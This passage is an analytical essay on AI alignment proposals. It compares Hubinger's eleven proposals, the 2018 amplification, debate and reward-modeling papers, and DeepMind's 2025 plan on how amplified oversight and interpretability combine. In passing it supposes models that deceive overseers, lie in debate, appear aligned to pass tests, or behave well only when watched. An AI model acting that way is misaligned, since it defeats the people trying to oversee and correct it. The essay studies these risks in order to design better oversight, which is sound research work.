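Hubinger's overview has eleven entries, including the seven combined designs compared earlier. The table lists all eleven in their original order.

| Proposal | Does the overseer have AI help? | Does anyone inspect the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | No | Yes, people check the trained model |
| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | Yes | Yes, at intervals |
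| Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Yes | Yes, and developers train on the result |
| Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Yes | Optional |
| Microscope AI | No | Yes, to rule out planning and to learn from the model |
| STEM AI | No | Yes, to check that the model thinks only about technical problems |
| Narrow reward modeling with transparency tools | No | Yes, as part of the training feedback |
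| Recursive reward modeling with relaxed adversarial training | Yes | Assumed |
| Debate with transparency tools | Yes | Yes, the debaters inspect each other |
| Amplification with an auxiliary reward and relaxed adversarial training | Yes | Implied |
| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning, with relaxed adversarial training | Yes | Yes, including the second model |

All seven entries with an amplified overseer also allow for inspection. Four other entries use transparency tools without an amplified overseer.

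Three of the seven are less clear cases than the others. For approval-based amplification, Hubinger mentions checking internals only as something the oversight might include. For recursive reward modeling, he considers whether the training would make M better at using transparency tools, which assumes that M has them. In the design with an auxiliary reward, the overseer looks for adversarial attacks, which it could do without examining the model's internals. If only explicit inspection by an amplified overseer counts, four remain.

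The lower figure probably understates how much these designs depend on transparency. All three doubtful entries use relaxed adversarial training, and the 2019 post on that method argued that an overseer can't confidently approve a model whose internals it can't interpret. Without transparency tools, an overseer in these designs would need some other evidence that the model was safe.

### Inspection without an amplified overseer

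The four remaining entries show that interpretability also had uses apart from oversight. In the first, developers train several agents together in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and accepting correction, to imitate the conditions that made humans cooperative. Hubinger cites OpenAI's hide-and-seek game as existing work of this kind. The environment provides the reward, so nobody has to judge hard answers during training. People use transparency tools afterwards to look for dangerous models. But the agents might learn to cooperate with each other and not with people, or to follow instructions only because doing so gains them resources.

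In microscope AI, the pure-prediction scheme described earlier, people study what a model has learned and make the decisions themselves. Interpretability makes the system useful as well as safe. For example, if a model learns to predict which bridges will fail, engineers could read its internal features to find out which combinations of load and corrosion matter, then design better bridges without using the model to generate designs. This use of interpretability has little to do with judging outputs.

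In STEM AI, developers train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it isn't thinking about anything else. A model that knows little about people should be worse at tricking them. Amplification doesn't fit this design, because a model that learns to imitate or help a person has to learn about people. So at least one proposal built on transparency conflicts with amplified oversight. STEM AI also has a large drawback. Hubinger points out that such a system couldn't help with alignment research, but the technology it produced might make advanced AI easier to build.

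Narrow reward modeling is much closer to the combined designs. It applies ordinary reward modeling to one kind of task, but the person who rates the agent's work also inspects the reward model with transparency tools, and her feedback on both shapes the training. She can inspect the agent in the same way. The agent learns to stop if it meets a situation too unlike its training. The proposal lacks only AI help for the person, and it belongs with the seven if the question is whether people had combined oversight with interpretability at all.

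### How much the count can show

Hubinger chose only proposals that had both an outer and an inner alignment component. This rule excludes amplification or debate on its own, which offers a training signal but no separate way to check what the model learned. Amplified oversight never appears alone in his list partly because of how he chose the entries.

The rule doesn't explain the whole result. An entry could have covered both components without transparency tools by combining amplification with ordinary adversarial training, in which the overseer searches for inputs that make the model fail but never looks inside it. The absence of such an entry fits Hubinger's view that an overseer who can't see inside the model would have great difficulty ruling out deception, and other researchers might have made a different list.

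The number seven also depends on how finely one divides the proposals. The amplified overseer can train M through imitation, approval, reward modeling or debate. Each of these could be combined with transparency tools, relaxed adversarial training or intermittent oversight, which makes twelve basic combinations. The overview contains five of them, plus two versions of imitative amplification with an extra objective. Hubinger notes that recursive reward modeling could also use intermittent oversight. If he had listed that separately, the count would have been eight.

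He also wrote his own versions of other people's proposals, so a combined entry in 2020 doesn't show that the people who invented its parts had already combined them. He thought they mostly hadn't. He wrote the overview partly because he thought earlier work on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling had concentrated on outer alignment and neglected inner alignment.

### Two ways to sort the list

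A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter also counted seven combined proposals. He described each as a recursive method for outer alignment plus a method for robustness (keeping the model from failing in new situations). Reinforcement learning with transparency tools and narrow reward modeling have the same two parts, but their outer alignment methods are not recursive. Microscope AI and STEM AI do not have this two-part form.

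This classification separates the parts by purpose, but the amplified overseer can serve both purposes, since Amp(M) can supply the training target as well as the safety check. Transparency can also serve both. If an overseer finds that a model copied an essay, it can use that finding to correct the essay's score and to learn something about how the model works.

The reviewer also thought that a reader could have pieced together most of the specific proposals from other blog posts, but that no single article had given a full picture of any of them. If so, before 2020 people often wrote about oversight and inspection separately, even when they had thought about both.

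Another researcher wondered why the overview contained these eleven proposals, when one could make many more by recombining their parts. He suggested comparing them along six dimensions instead:

- how much they rely on good supervision
- how much they rely on a particular structure, such as a tree of agents with separate tasks
- how much the AI systems compete with each other
- how much they use natural language
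- how much they depend on interpretability
- how much they depend on the training environment

Supervision and interpretability are separate dimensions here, so a proposal can depend heavily on both, on one or on neither. Imitative amplification requires the most from a supervisor, because she has to identify a good action at every step. In approval-based amplification she only has to recognise one. Microscope AI needs no such supervisor, but people must understand the model in detail. They might need to do so only once, whereas relaxed adversarial training requires tools that work repeatedly throughout training. He thought adversarial training required the ability to generate examples of misbehaviour, and he expected this to be even harder to achieve than a detailed understanding.

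He also suggested asking how better interpretability could improve each form of amplification. He was treating the combination as a promising source of new proposals, which is a weaker claim than that amplification had always included interpretability.

### The papers of 2018

The original papers on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling give inspection very different roles.

Christiano and colleagues were trying to build a training signal for tasks that people can't judge or perform alone. Their method doesn't involve inspecting the trained model. Amplification also doesn't necessarily make the model easier to understand. A person splits each question into parts that she can follow, but developers discard this structure after training. Christiano and colleagues say that the trained model will generally not work in the same way and may learn to treat a problem as a whole.

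A person reviewing a hundred-page design might ask separately about suppliers, deadlines and cooling. The trained model could name the biggest risk without considering those questions one at a time. This lets it find faster methods, but the reviewer's questions are then not a record of its reasoning, so an overseer who wants to know how it reached its answer needs other evidence.

Leike and colleagues discuss training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning, including steps the expert would normally leave unstated. They say this aims for better interpretability and greater trust than recursive reward modeling. That hope seems reasonable while the model still writes out its subquestions and answers. It is weaker once developers train a new model to predict the final answers directly, which Leike and colleagues suggest as one improvement.

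Irving and colleagues suggested several variations on the basic debate game, including one in which each debater could see the other's activations from earlier turns. They thought this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". In the holiday example, suppose the debater who recommends Bali claims that an expedited passport takes two weeks, while its activations represent six weeks. Its opponent could discover the lie, but would still have to convince a judge who sees only the debaters' statements.

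"Trivial" may be too optimistic. Two debaters with the same weights would represent information in the same way, which should help, but a debater must still learn which activations matter. Sharing activations also had a narrower purpose than in the 2020 version. Irving and colleagues wanted to bring the debaters closer to perfect play and so to honest answers. In the 2020 version, the debaters inspect each other for dangerous reasoning, which shifts the aim from better answers towards inner alignment.

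Irving and colleagues write that debate doesn't address distributional shift, where a model encounters situations unlike its training, and that a complete solution would probably need other methods alongside debate. They add that the training process could be unsafe even if perfect players would be honest. They list the interaction between debate and other safety methods as future work.

The paper on recursive reward modeling comes closest to the later combined proposals. Leike and colleagues give a neural network's activations as an example of something too complex for a person to evaluate directly. Oversight and interpretability depend on each other here, because the person needs an assistant to interpret the activations, and what she learns from them can improve her feedback.

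Leike and colleagues make it optional for users to rate the reasoning that produced an outcome, and warn that this could be difficult if the agent isn't very interpretable. A user training an agent to write a fantasy novel can rate only the finished book and still be following the method. The 2020 version instead makes the overseer's check part of training.

The paper's structure also separates interpretability from training. Leike and colleagues discuss ten approaches to the difficulties of reward modeling, including adversarial training and better uncertainty estimates, but not interpretability. They cover interpretability in a later section on establishing trust in an agent, alongside design choices, testing, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. That placement makes it mainly a way to check whether training has worked.

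All three papers therefore support a real division between building a training signal and checking what a model has learned. They are weaker evidence that separate groups of people worked on the two problems. Leike and colleagues recount that *Concrete problems in AI safety* (2016) used the name "scalable oversight" for training an agent with only sparse human feedback. Its co-authors included Christiano and Olah, who later led OpenAI's interpretability team. Olah also helped design the first debate experiments. In February 2018, months before the amplification paper, Christiano argued that an overseer would need transparency. Shared authorship shows that the groups were in contact, but it is little evidence of how any laboratory divided its staff or money.

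### Google DeepMind's plan

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan has the clearest separate headings for oversight and interpretability. Shah and colleagues put amplified oversight under "Training an aligned model", alongside "Guiding model behavior" and "Robust training". They put monitoring and computer security under "Defending against a misaligned model", and interpretability under "Enabling stronger defenses", alongside uncertainty and safer design patterns. The chapter on misalignment opens with amplified oversight, and the part on interpretability begins about twenty pages later.

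The text under each of these headings connects its topic to the other. Under amplified oversight, Shah and colleagues say the key idea is to have AI systems help identify the reasons for an output, which concerns how the model works as well as whether its answer is right. Under interpretability, the possible uses they list include giving an overseer information about the model's reasoning, finding misaligned models that pass every test by appearing aligned, and checking whether a model's explanation of an answer matches the computation that produced it.

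That check matters for amplified oversight too. If a contract-writing model says it added a clause to protect the buyer, an overseer may rate the clause highly because the explanation is convincing. A tool that showed the model's real reason could change the rating, and might also reveal that the model was trying to deceive the overseer.

The contents list has another sign of the connection. The plan introduces its general approach to misalignment under the title "Informed oversight", Christiano's 2016 term for the combined problem, and then divides the work between different headings.

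Shah and colleagues also discuss internals under "Guiding model behavior". They suggest that developers could use internals to make a more targeted change to a model after an overseer has judged its output, so that training needs fewer examples. For example, if an overseer finds a bad clause and a tool identifies the features that led to it, developers could concentrate the correction on those features. The same training step would then use both the overseer's judgment and the tool.

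The plan uses each method in several places, though its headings give each one main place. Outside training, for example, amplified oversight could also help with monitoring. A lightweight system examines all of a model's outputs and passes the most suspicious ones to more resource-intensive monitors, which could use amplified oversight.

Shah and colleagues describe their plan as most similar to Anthropic's 2023 plan, but say theirs puts much more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. They contrast their plan with OpenAI's 2022 plan, which focused on automating alignment research. They support automating this research where possible to speed it up, but don't make it their main aim. None of the differences they mention concerns whether to combine oversight with interpretability.

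### Where the division is real

The headings in the 2025 plan also reflect a substantive choice. In principle, a developer could follow its main route to an aligned model without any interpretability. Amplified oversight would distinguish good behaviour from bad, training would reinforce the good behaviour, and robust training would extend that behaviour to more situations. If some misalignment remained, monitoring and security would limit the damage. Interpretability could strengthen several of these steps, but Shah and colleagues don't treat it as a prerequisite.

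This differs from the 2019 version of relaxed adversarial training, where the overseer needs to read the model before approving it, partly because the two proposals have different goals. Christiano wanted assurance about the worst case. Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities will improve without very large sudden jumps, so their methods don't have to work for arbitrarily capable systems. They plan for the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. If their assumption is right, an overseer with AI help and no view of the internals might be good enough for some time. If capabilities jump, developers could still be relying on such an overseer after it has stopped being good enough.

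The two fields were also at different stages. Shah and colleagues wanted measures that developers could add quickly to existing training methods, because they found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, but they thought interpretability still needed substantial investment in basic science. Researchers can do that work without deciding how an overseer will use the results, and others can improve debate without waiting for better interpretability tools. This is a good practical reason to list the two separately, and perhaps to give them separate teams, even if the methods eventually belong in one system.

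Even once the tools work, developers may want to keep some of them out of training, as Shah and colleagues suggest for monitors. They would then deliberately use the two kinds of evidence for different purposes, regardless of which headings the proposals appear under.

Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, can divide along similar lines. Shah and colleagues describe one kind that relies on the incentives in training. A developer might argue that the overseer was good enough to penalise any harmful clauses the contract model wrote, so the model should have learned not to write them. Another kind relies on understanding the finished model. The developer would have to analyse its computation well enough to show that it writes only safe contracts, without checking every possible request. Amplified oversight mainly supports the first kind of argument, and interpretability mainly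 supports the second.

Neither oversight nor interpretability is sufficient on its own yet. Shah and colleagues say that we are far from any safety case based on understanding. A safety case based on incentives would fail for a model like the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Partial interpretability could help detect such failures without certifying the whole model. If an inspection showed that the contract model chose clauses based on whether anyone would read them, the developer would know that the incentives had failed, even if every contract in training had been harmless.
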